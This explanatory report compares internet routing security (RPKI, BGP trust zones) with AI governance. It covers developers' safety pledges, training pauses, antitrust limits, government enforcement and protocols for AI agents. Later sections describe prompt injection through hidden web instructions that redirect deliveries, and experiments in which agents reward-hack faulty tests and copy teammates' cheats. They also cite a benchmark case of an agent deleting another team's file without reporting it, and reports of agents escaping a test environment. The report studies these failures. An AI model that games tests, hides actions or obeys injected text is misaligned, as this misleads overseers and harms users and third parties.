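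A registry can do similar damage by accident, and so can an intruder, as when someone used a stolen password to change Orange España's records. Registries can also use access to RPKI as a bargaining tool. Until September 2022, organisations with address blocks older than ARIN had to agree that they had no property rights in them before they could sign the ARIN agreement needed for RPKI. ARIN dropped the clause but still does not recognise such rights, and Clark and colleagues report that some holders hesitate to sign.

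Two safeguards reduce the danger, but both have limits. An operator can tell its own software to ignore a particular RPKI record. Networks that want to help the clinic could use this to keep its route during a dispute, but each would have to make the exception itself. Schulmann and colleagues warn that a badly chosen exception can let a hijack through. An address holder can also run its own certificate system instead of using the registry's. It then controls what it publishes, but the registry can still revoke its certificate.

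Routers also fall back on ordinary BGP when they lose contact with the checking software for long enough. An outage therefore removes protection but usually leaves connections intact. This also means that an attacker who can cause an outage can switch the protection off. The IETF's *RPKI Repository Problem Statement* (2026), a draft based partly on a survey of network administrators, concludes that the current system of about 60 independent repositories cannot provide reliable access to the data. Each authority must publish its records at its own site, so networks depend on that site for updates.

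The five regional registries also plan to limit what each registry's root certificate covers. CADE's *NRO publishes 2026–2028 strategy focused on governance, security, and IPv6* lists a document on "Trust Anchor Constraints" among their coming work. Such constraints are meant to make each root certificate count only for the addresses its registry manages, so that an error at ARIN could no longer invalidate a European network's routes. They would not help the clinic, whose problem is with its own registry.

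### Protecting a region instead of the whole internet

Clark and colleagues doubt that BGP can ever be secure everywhere, because some networks belong to attackers. They propose a *zone of trust*, a connected group of carriers that check what enters the group and protect the customers attached to it. Each member must either buy no transit or have another member as its provider.

If North and South from the clinic example joined such a zone, it would work as follows:

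1. The clinic announces its prefix to North. North knows which network number and addresses belong to the clinic, so it adds a tag that marks the route as verified and passes it to South.
2. The hosting company announces the clinic's prefix to South as its own. South knows that it is not, and drops the route.
3. The hosting company tries again with the forged path 64510 64496. South cannot check a path with two networks on it, so it accepts the route without a tag.
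4. South now has two routes to the same prefix and must choose the tagged one from North, even though the other comes from a paying customer. The school's data reaches the clinic.

The leak from the first example would also fail at the fourth step. A forged route to a more specific /25 would have no tagged route competing with it, so the clinic still needs its ROA, which obliges members to reject the /25.

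The fourth step prevents the downgrade attacks that Lychev and colleagues described. It is also the hardest step to accept, since few of the operators they surveyed wanted to put security ahead of cost.

In return, a carrier in the zone would have something to sell: it could tell a customer that no false route to another attached customer's signed prefix should reach it through the zone. A MANRS member that filters well makes the internet slightly safer but cannot promise its own customers much. Small networks would need no new equipment. Clark and colleagues would prefer most of them to stay outside the zone as customers, because a route leaked by a member could carry the tag.

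Clark and colleagues used a map of the internet as it stood in May 2024 to estimate how many networks a zone would protect. The MANRS members that already formed a connected region had 28,592 networks as direct customers, more than a third of all networks on the internet. A zone made up of the 600 networks with the most customers would protect 53,563, a little over two-thirds. The second estimate is optimistic because those 600 include large carriers that had declined to join even MANRS.

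Many of these networks would also remain partly exposed, because they could still receive false routes from another provider outside the zone or from the many peers they exchange traffic with directly. Depending on the size of the zone, between 30 and almost 60 percent of its customers would have practically no such connections. The rest would have to check the routes they receive from other neighbours or accept the risk.

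The zone depends on its members' honesty, so each would have to share its view of the routing system with a public archive. Auditors would judge each member by the views its neighbours in the zone shared, because a dishonest member could falsify its own. They could see whether a member had tagged a route it could not have checked, let in an Invalid one or removed another member's tag. An offender would lose the right to tag routes but stay connected to the internet. Clark and colleagues model this penalty on the way web browser makers stop trusting companies that issue false website certificates.

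The comparison with browsers is a little generous, because a few browser makers can shut out a certificate company without losing any revenue, whereas carriers would be judging their own peers and customers. MANRS has shown little willingness to do that. Auditing would also need permanent staff, and impostors could still trick a provider into connecting them as somebody else's network. But the penalty is mild enough that members might impose it, and the benefit does not depend on the rest of the world joining.

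Small regions of this kind already exist. Internet2, the American research and education network, tracks every network behind its members and filters their announcements accordingly. Clark and colleagues consider routes from it practically free of risk.

SCION, which researchers proposed in 2011, goes further and replaces BGP. It divides networks into separate trust domains so that a false route or a fault in one domain does not spread to the others. Highly trusted networks connect the domains. Adopting SCION requires changing both the packet format and the routing protocol, and Clark and colleagues report that it has not achieved significant use between networks.

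Swiss banking is a small exception. The Secure Swiss Finance Network, which the Swiss National Bank and the financial infrastructure company SIX launched in 2021, uses SCION to connect banks to the country's interbank payment system. The central bank and SIX could set the conditions for joining because the banks are a closed group that depends on a few shared services. A public website, by contrast, has to be reachable from tens of thousands of networks that haven't agreed to any such conditions.

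## What AI developers promised and what they did

When the US government asked AI companies for safety promises in 2023, it lacked the kind of power over them that the Swiss central bank has over the banks in its network, and nobody in government was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises. Developers have since made some of their promises conditional on what rivals do. Governments have gained real power over the release of new models, but less over their training.

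### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
- share what they learned about risks with governments and one another;
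- protect their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run;
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
- help people recognise AI-generated content;
- publish their models' abilities and limits;
- study risks to society;
- support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The original commitments covered only models more powerful than the best in the industry at the time. Read literally, they did not apply to a company whose models stayed slightly behind the leader's. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

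The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more demanding. The first 16 signatories included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, as well as the main American developers. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below that level.

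Each company chose its own thresholds, and no organisation could expel a signatory. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). There were 20 signatories by then, so about 60 percent had kept their promise to publish a framework, which was the easiest promise to check.

### How companies scored on the White House pledges

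University researchers made the most thorough check of the 2023 pledges. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of the pledges to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats or reported its models' limitations. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and gave the company a 1 on each indicator for which they found enough evidence and a 0 on the rest.

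The average score across the 16 companies was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, or four indicators. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The exceptions were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. This commitment matters because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

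The scores are best read as a measure of how much evidence each company made public. A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail. Some signatories also trained few models of their own and so had few weights to guard. A high score is equally weak evidence of safety, since a company could earn a point for advancing safety research without showing that the research had made any product safer.

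Early signatories tended to score higher, and the top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. As with MANRS, selection may explain their lead, and Wang and colleagues could not rule that out because they had scores from only one date. They recommend that future signatories report within about six months what they have done to meet each commitment, especially what they have changed.

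### Newer ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, now grades companies twice a year. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas. The experts also criticised it for "questionable military engagements".

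According to AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), the index found that the industry as a whole was failing to deal with threats to human existence. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that leading companies have quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

The institute has a strong view on how dangerous AI is, which may affect which questions it includes in the index. But the finding that companies weakened their promises depends less on the experts' opinions than the grades do, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published document. A low grade carries no penalty beyond bad publicity.

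### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies wrote into their frameworks that they might relax their safeguards if a competitor did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to do so only after confirming that the risks have changed, announcing the adjustment, and judging that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

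The reasoning behind such clauses is that one company's safeguards achieve little if criminals can use a rival's unprotected model instead. This is often true of misuse, but it is less convincing for accidents inside a company, because a second badly secured laboratory adds its own risk whatever the first one does. The clauses also allow standards to fall in a chain, where one company drops a safeguard, a second cites the first, and a third cites both.

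Anthropic went further in February 2026 by removing the unilateral commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to pause if it could not put in place the safeguards that a more capable model required. The new version separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace.

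That argument has some merit, but it applied equally when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. A commitment to pause matters mainly when a developer has strong reasons not to pause, and competition from rivals is the main one. Dropping the commitment also seems to have done Anthropic little harm with investors. Nine months later, it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

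#### When a conditional promise can work

A company can also make a conditional promise in the other direction and offer to pause for as long as its rival does. Suppose two equally matched developers are considering a 12-month pause. The invented figures below show what each month is worth to one of them, counting both business and safety.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | +3 | −4 |
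| Company continues | +8 | 0 |

Without a promise, each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does. So both continue and get 0, although each could have had 3 a month.

Now suppose each company promises to pause for as long as the other does. A company that keeps its word for the year gets 36. One that secretly continues gets 8 a month until its rival notices and resumes, and nothing after that. A cheat caught after four months gets 32, less than it would have got by pausing, but one caught after five months gets 40, which is more.

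How well the promise works depends on how well companies can monitor their rivals. They can see when a rival releases a model, which makes OpenAI's clause fairly easy to apply. But they can't readily see a rival's training runs, so a mutual promise to delay training would need inspectors or another source of reliable information.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers slowed some of their work in 2026 without waiting for such an arrangement. In August, OpenAI tied the pace of its development to stronger monitoring and security. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second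 time because its agents had again escaped a closed test environment.

Two days after that report, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would develop into *safety cases*, the detailed arguments about risk that industries such as aviation use. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in such industries.

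On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay could last longer if progress is unsatisfactory.

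Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Anthropic took this step nine months after it removed its commitment to pause, so a company may delay without a binding promise. But Anthropic also chose the length of the delay and the standard for ending it, and outsiders have no obvious way to check either.

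#### Six weeks or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, considers the delay much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect. Anthropic is delaying one training run but not the rest of its research. Its staff and existing models can keep improving the methods that the next run will use, and so recover most of the lost time.

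Lifland expects more from another step in Amodei's essay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. If Anthropic kept doing this for as long as AI was speeding up its own development, the forecasters expect that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei suggests that a law could require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the rule applied to every small improvement from January 2027.

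These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, built by people who want a much longer slowdown. They also measure only delay. Six weeks of security work could make the next model safer, which was Anthropic's stated purpose, even if it barely delayed that model. Still, the two judgements of the delay are compatible, because six weeks can be a large sacrifice for one company in a close race and make almost no difference to when the world has dangerous AI.

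#### Leading by example

Amodei defends Anthropic's wider strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a careful practice is possible and market pressure leads others to copy it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an example from Amodei. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

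Competition for scarce researchers could spread safety practices without an enforcer, because it rewards early adopters immediately. The evidence is one executive's recollection, however, and Amodei does not say which practices spread or how thoroughly rivals adopted them. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts staff. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to set an example, which encourages others to race too. He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

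Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time the world needs. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

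### When slowing down together may be illegal

A joint slowdown would spare each company the disadvantage of pausing alone. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on that ground in California on 18 September 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

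The plaintiffs argue that the agreement largely took shape on 12 September. Amodei published an essay that day calling for a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They say that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. They do not object to companies slowing down independently or asking the government for rules.

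The plaintiffs will have to show that an agreement existed, and public replies to an essay may show only that four executives held similar opinions. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation if company lawyers advise against any meeting that could strengthen it.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

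Some opponents doubt the companies' motives. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, more than Amodei had requested in public. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that they want protection from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, also questioned whether companies that seek an exemption are sincere in asking for regulation.

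#### What antitrust experts advise

Most of the experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Chamber, a business lobby, published their comments without names or a count, so they are informed opinions rather than survey results.

Several experts thought courts could handle safety cooperation under the *rule of reason*, by weighing whether an agreement helps competition more than it harms it. A company can also describe its plan to the Justice Department and request a *business review letter*, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. One expert recommended this route but had little confidence in today's agencies, and another stressed that the department would have to reply promptly. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4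 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

One respondent cited *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. An AI company would be making a similar argument if it defended a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes AI unsafe.

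The law therefore probably leaves more room for some agreements than for others. Suppose two developers agree on a common test for hacking ability, publish it, and each decide separately what to do with the results. Their agreement resembles an ordinary technical standard, like the practices MANRS members agree on. If the same two developers agree that neither will train a new model before March, they stop competing over how soon customers get something better. This second agreement would more directly address the problem in the 12-month pause example, but it carries more legal risk. The companies could avoid most of that risk if the government imposed the delay itself.

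### Who can already enforce

The European Union, the US government and California now have some power to enforce safety rules on AI developers, although each one's power has gaps.

The European Union has the widest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers the companies' internal tests.

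The US government acted sooner and with less legal preparation. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not require a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

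The government was worried about the models' hacking abilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). It then asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model, and OpenAI complied until the public release on 9 July. A request described as voluntary is harder to refuse when the government has just forced a competitor to withdraw its products. This power is also unpredictable. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by the end of June some people in the industry wanted the Biden administration's approach back.

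California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. Unlike the early pledges, these frameworks are enforceable, but developers still write them and can weaken them later if they publish the new version with their reasons. A $1 million fine is also tiny for a company that has just raised $81 billion. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

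Courts are another possible enforcer, since people harmed by an AI product can sue. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei argues that complying with AI laws should not protect a developer from such suits, and that a federal law should leave states free to set stricter rules. He also wants independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside each company, and wants the government to have the power to block dangerous training as well as dangerous releases. Lifland supports both proposals but expects bitter disputes over what to block, because the science of risk assessment is immature.

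#### Foreign developers and open weights

Each authority's reach depends on where a developer does business and whether it keeps control of its model. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own computers.

| Authority | Main power over developers | Foreign developers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its provider | Covers those that offer a model in the EU | Exempts some open-source models from certain duties, but not the most powerful ones |
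| US government | Seek early access and restrict exports | Little direct power over models built and run abroad | Can press an American developer before publication |
| California | Fine a developer for breaking its own framework | Hard to apply to a company with no business in the state | Applies the same duties to large developers |

A regulator cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. It can fine the developer and order websites in its territory to remove the files, but the copies on private computers will still work. It therefore has to act before publication, which requires power over the developer.

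For a Chinese developer, that power lies mainly with the Chinese government. Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment for many public generative AI services, though those rules mostly concern content. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a Chinese company published the weights of a model as capable as the one the US government had withheld, the American restriction would have delayed access to that capability by about a year at most.

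## AI agents and deployers as a network of independent actors

Once a developer releases a model, thousands of companies can run agents on it, and no authority oversees them all. These deployers resemble the internet's networks more closely than the handful of leading developers do. A shop, a bank and a hospital can each run agents under their own rules. The agents exchange messages automatically, often with unfamiliar parties. Each message includes claims about who sent it and what the sender may do, and the receiver has to accept or reject those claims, much as a router accepts or rejects a route announcement.

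In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison, naming BGP among the systems the internet relies on and expecting agents to need shared protocols too. The comparison is imperfect because a BGP announcement contains a few fixed fields, whereas agents read ordinary language. A dishonest message can therefore persuade an agent to do something as well as misinform it.

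### One order between two firms

Suppose Alder, a building firm, uses an AI agent to buy materials, and Birch, a wholesaler, uses one to take orders. Neither firm has installed any special safeguards.

1. Alder's purchasing manager tells the firm's agent to buy 40 pumps for no more than €10,000.
2. The agent reads several suppliers' websites and contacts Birch's agent.
3. It writes that it acts for Alder, that the manager has approved the order, and that the pumps should go to Alder's new warehouse.
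4. Birch's agent answers that it acts for Birch and can offer the pumps for €9,600.
5. Alder's agent accepts. Birch's agent then books a haulier through the haulier's own agent, adding that Alder will pay for delivery.

Nobody has verified any of these claims:

| Claim | Who relies on it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's agent acts for Alder | Birch | Anyone can write the same sentence |
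| The manager approved this order | Birch | The agent misread its instructions, or obeyed someone else's |
| The warehouse belongs to Alder | Birch | A thief supplied the address |
| The seller's agent acts for Birch and may set the price | Alder | The seller is an impostor, or the agent has no such power |
| Alder will pay for delivery | The haulier | Alder never agreed to it |

An impostor posing as Alder resembles a network that hijacks a prefix. If Alder's real agent orders 400 pumps instead of 40, the fault is closer to a route leak, since a genuine sender has exceeded its intended scope. A signature would expose the impostor but not stop the real agent, whose signature is valid. The haulier is like the school in the routing example, because it hears about Alder only from Birch and has no original statement to check.

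The second claim can also fail through *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. A supplier's web page might contain a hidden instruction to send all deliveries to a certain address. A human clerk who found the new address odd could call Alder to check, but an agent that handles thousands of orders an hour might not.

### Protocols for identity and authority

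The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Birch could offer its ordering system through MCP and require authorization. Alder's manager would log in to Birch's site once and approve a *token*, a digital pass that might let the agent place orders up to €10,000 and do nothing else. Birch would refuse requests without a valid token and could cancel the token at any time. This authorization method builds on OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons.

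MCP has support from across the industry. The Linux Foundation (2025), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, lists it among the founding contributions to its Agentic AI Foundation. But the MCP specification made authorization optional, so its spread does not show how many firms require tokens. A firm that requires them benefits immediately, whatever its competitors do. The token proves that the manager gave the agent certain powers, but not that she wanted these pumps.

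Google's Agent2Agent protocol, announced in April 2025, lets agents from different firms find one another and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do, where to reach it and how callers must identify themselves. More than 50 companies backed the protocol at its launch, though a company can back a protocol without using it. A firm gains nothing by adopting it alone, because there are no other firm's agents to work with, but two business partners can benefit even if no one else adopts it. The agent's owner writes the card and can sign it, which proves that the owner published the card but not that the card is accurate.

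The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is drafting a way for agents to sign their requests to websites. The company that runs an agent publishes a key, which websites use to check the signature. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and Cloudflare checks such signatures for the websites it protects. The signature identifies the company running the agent, which may be neither Alder nor its manager. Other IETF drafts would extend OAuth so that a token identifies both the user and the agent.

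A website that checks signatures can recognise the agents that sign, but it can't safely turn the others away until most honest agents sign. Suppose 900 honest agents and 100 malicious ones visit an online shop in a day, and none of the malicious ones sign. If 20 percent of the honest agents sign, a shop that blocks unsigned requests turns away 720 honest agents to stop 100 malicious ones. If 95 percent sign, it turns away only 45. Networks face the same difficulty in rejecting unsigned routes. But a few large companies run many of the agents, so signing could become common faster than it did in routing.

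#### Infrastructure outside the agent

Chan and colleagues propose a wider set of tools, which they call *agent infrastructure*. These are technical systems and shared protocols that sit outside the agents and shape how they interact with the world. In their analogy, training a model to behave well is like training drivers, and agent infrastructure is like traffic lights and speed cameras.

*Identity binding* is the tool most relevant to Birch's problem. It means verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or its actions. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it if the agent caused harm, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. The technical link is a weak point because people can strip identifying data from a message and may be able to remove watermarks.

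Chan and colleagues expect some platforms to require identity binding to protect themselves. They cite a man who used automated music and fake listeners to obtain more than $10 million in royalties from Spotify. But they do not recommend identity binding for every use, because losing anonymity could expose people to harassment and deter whistleblowers.

The tools differ in how much they offer a firm that adopts them alone:

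| Tool | What it does | Does a lone adopter benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| MCP authorization | Limits what an agent may do on a firm's system | Yes, the firm that demands tokens |
| Agent2Agent | Lets firms' agents exchange tasks | No, but two partners do |
| Signed web requests | Show which company runs an agent | Little, until large websites check |
| Identity binding | Links an agent to a person or company | Somewhat, if customers prefer accountable partners |
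| Certification | Vouches for an agent's safeguards or behaviour | No, until others trust the certifier |
| Oversight layers | Let a user step in before an agent acts | Yes |
| Rollbacks | Undo an agent's actions | Yes on its own systems, but elsewhere only with the other side's help |

Certification could put the most pressure on careless deployers. If agents refused to deal with uncertified partners, a deployer that left out safeguards would lose business. Web browsers put similar pressure on unencrypted sites by warning users about them, but a few companies make nearly all browsers. Firms that run agents would have to agree on which certificates to accept.

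### Should governments build it?

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan doubts that governments need to build much of this infrastructure, arguing that companies will provide most of it because it makes their products more useful. Customers prefer agents they can control, so developers have a reason to offer spending limits and undo functions. Websites want to keep spam out and let paying customers' agents in. Private companies also promoted encryption on the web, and demand for security tends to rise after a highly visible failure.

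Chan sees a stronger case for government action where the danger is shared. Suppose many firms manage their inventory with agents from the same AI company. An attacker could hijack all of their agents by hiding one instruction on a supplier's website. Customers seldom choose an agent because it reduces such risks, and competitors may be unwilling to pool the data that would reveal an attack. Governments could support joint monitoring, or emergency "circuit breakers" that suspend agents' activities as stock exchanges suspend trading.

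When governments build systems for AI agents, officials may lack the technical skill, companies may lobby for rules that suit them, and users may stay away for fear of surveillance. Chan concludes that governments are clearly needed only to let agents prove a government-issued identity. Otherwise, they should monitor whether private systems are secure, work together and treat all agents fairly, and intervene if there is evidence that they fail.

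This is sensible for tools that benefit their buyers, but it is riskier for shared dangers. By Chan's own account, the United States set up its council for monitoring financial risks only after the crisis of 2008, and standardised circuit breakers only after the crash of 1987. The history of internet routing also gives little reason to expect a visible failure to change the behaviour of companies it did not harm.

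### How cheating spreads between agents

Identity checks don't help if properly identified agents learn bad conduct from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested for this in 17 preregistered experiments. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for instance with code written to return the wrong answer for that test. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file of their teammates' earlier code. In most cases, an automatic check had labelled each entry "accepted" if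 it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because teammates worked on the same problem and agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than others.

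A later experiment avoided that difficulty by planting the cheats. When the file contained one accepted cheat instead of none, cheating rose from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. The 44 percent for gpt-5.6-luna is high because these agents' instructions explained that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In another experiment, that explanation led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat with no example to copy.

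Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. In a separate test, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a note said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised it. Labelling cheats as rejected clearly helped, but agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass a test they could not pass without cheating. Deleting that code might work better, but Vaid leaves this to future research.

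Warnings from honest agents worked well if the system had not already accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the example of the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did when it was labeled "accepted".

In the experiments closest to a network of independent actors, Vaid placed 256 agents in a grid or a random pattern, where each saw the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. When honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But on a second problem, no agent copied the planted cheat, so whether cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

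The evidence is also narrower than the total of 20,111 agents suggests. Vaid counts an agent again in each round, so 2,292 agents in the networks account for 9,167 of the total. One model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounts for 16,129. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. Alder and Birch would probably run different models and would not show each other all their work, so the results apply more directly to a team of agents inside one firm than to them.

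Models also differ in how they respond to an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 saw one in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. In an earlier study by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid mentions, an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

#### Cheating rates by model

A deployer can now compare models before choosing one. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from the same test reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

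| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

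Deployers could use these figures to pressure developers, and the gaps are large enough to matter. But the percentages depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose, and Vaid's results suggest that a model's rate can change a lot once it sees other agents' work. A deployer also has more reason to avoid a model that fakes work for its own users than one that causes trouble for strangers.

### Harm to outsiders

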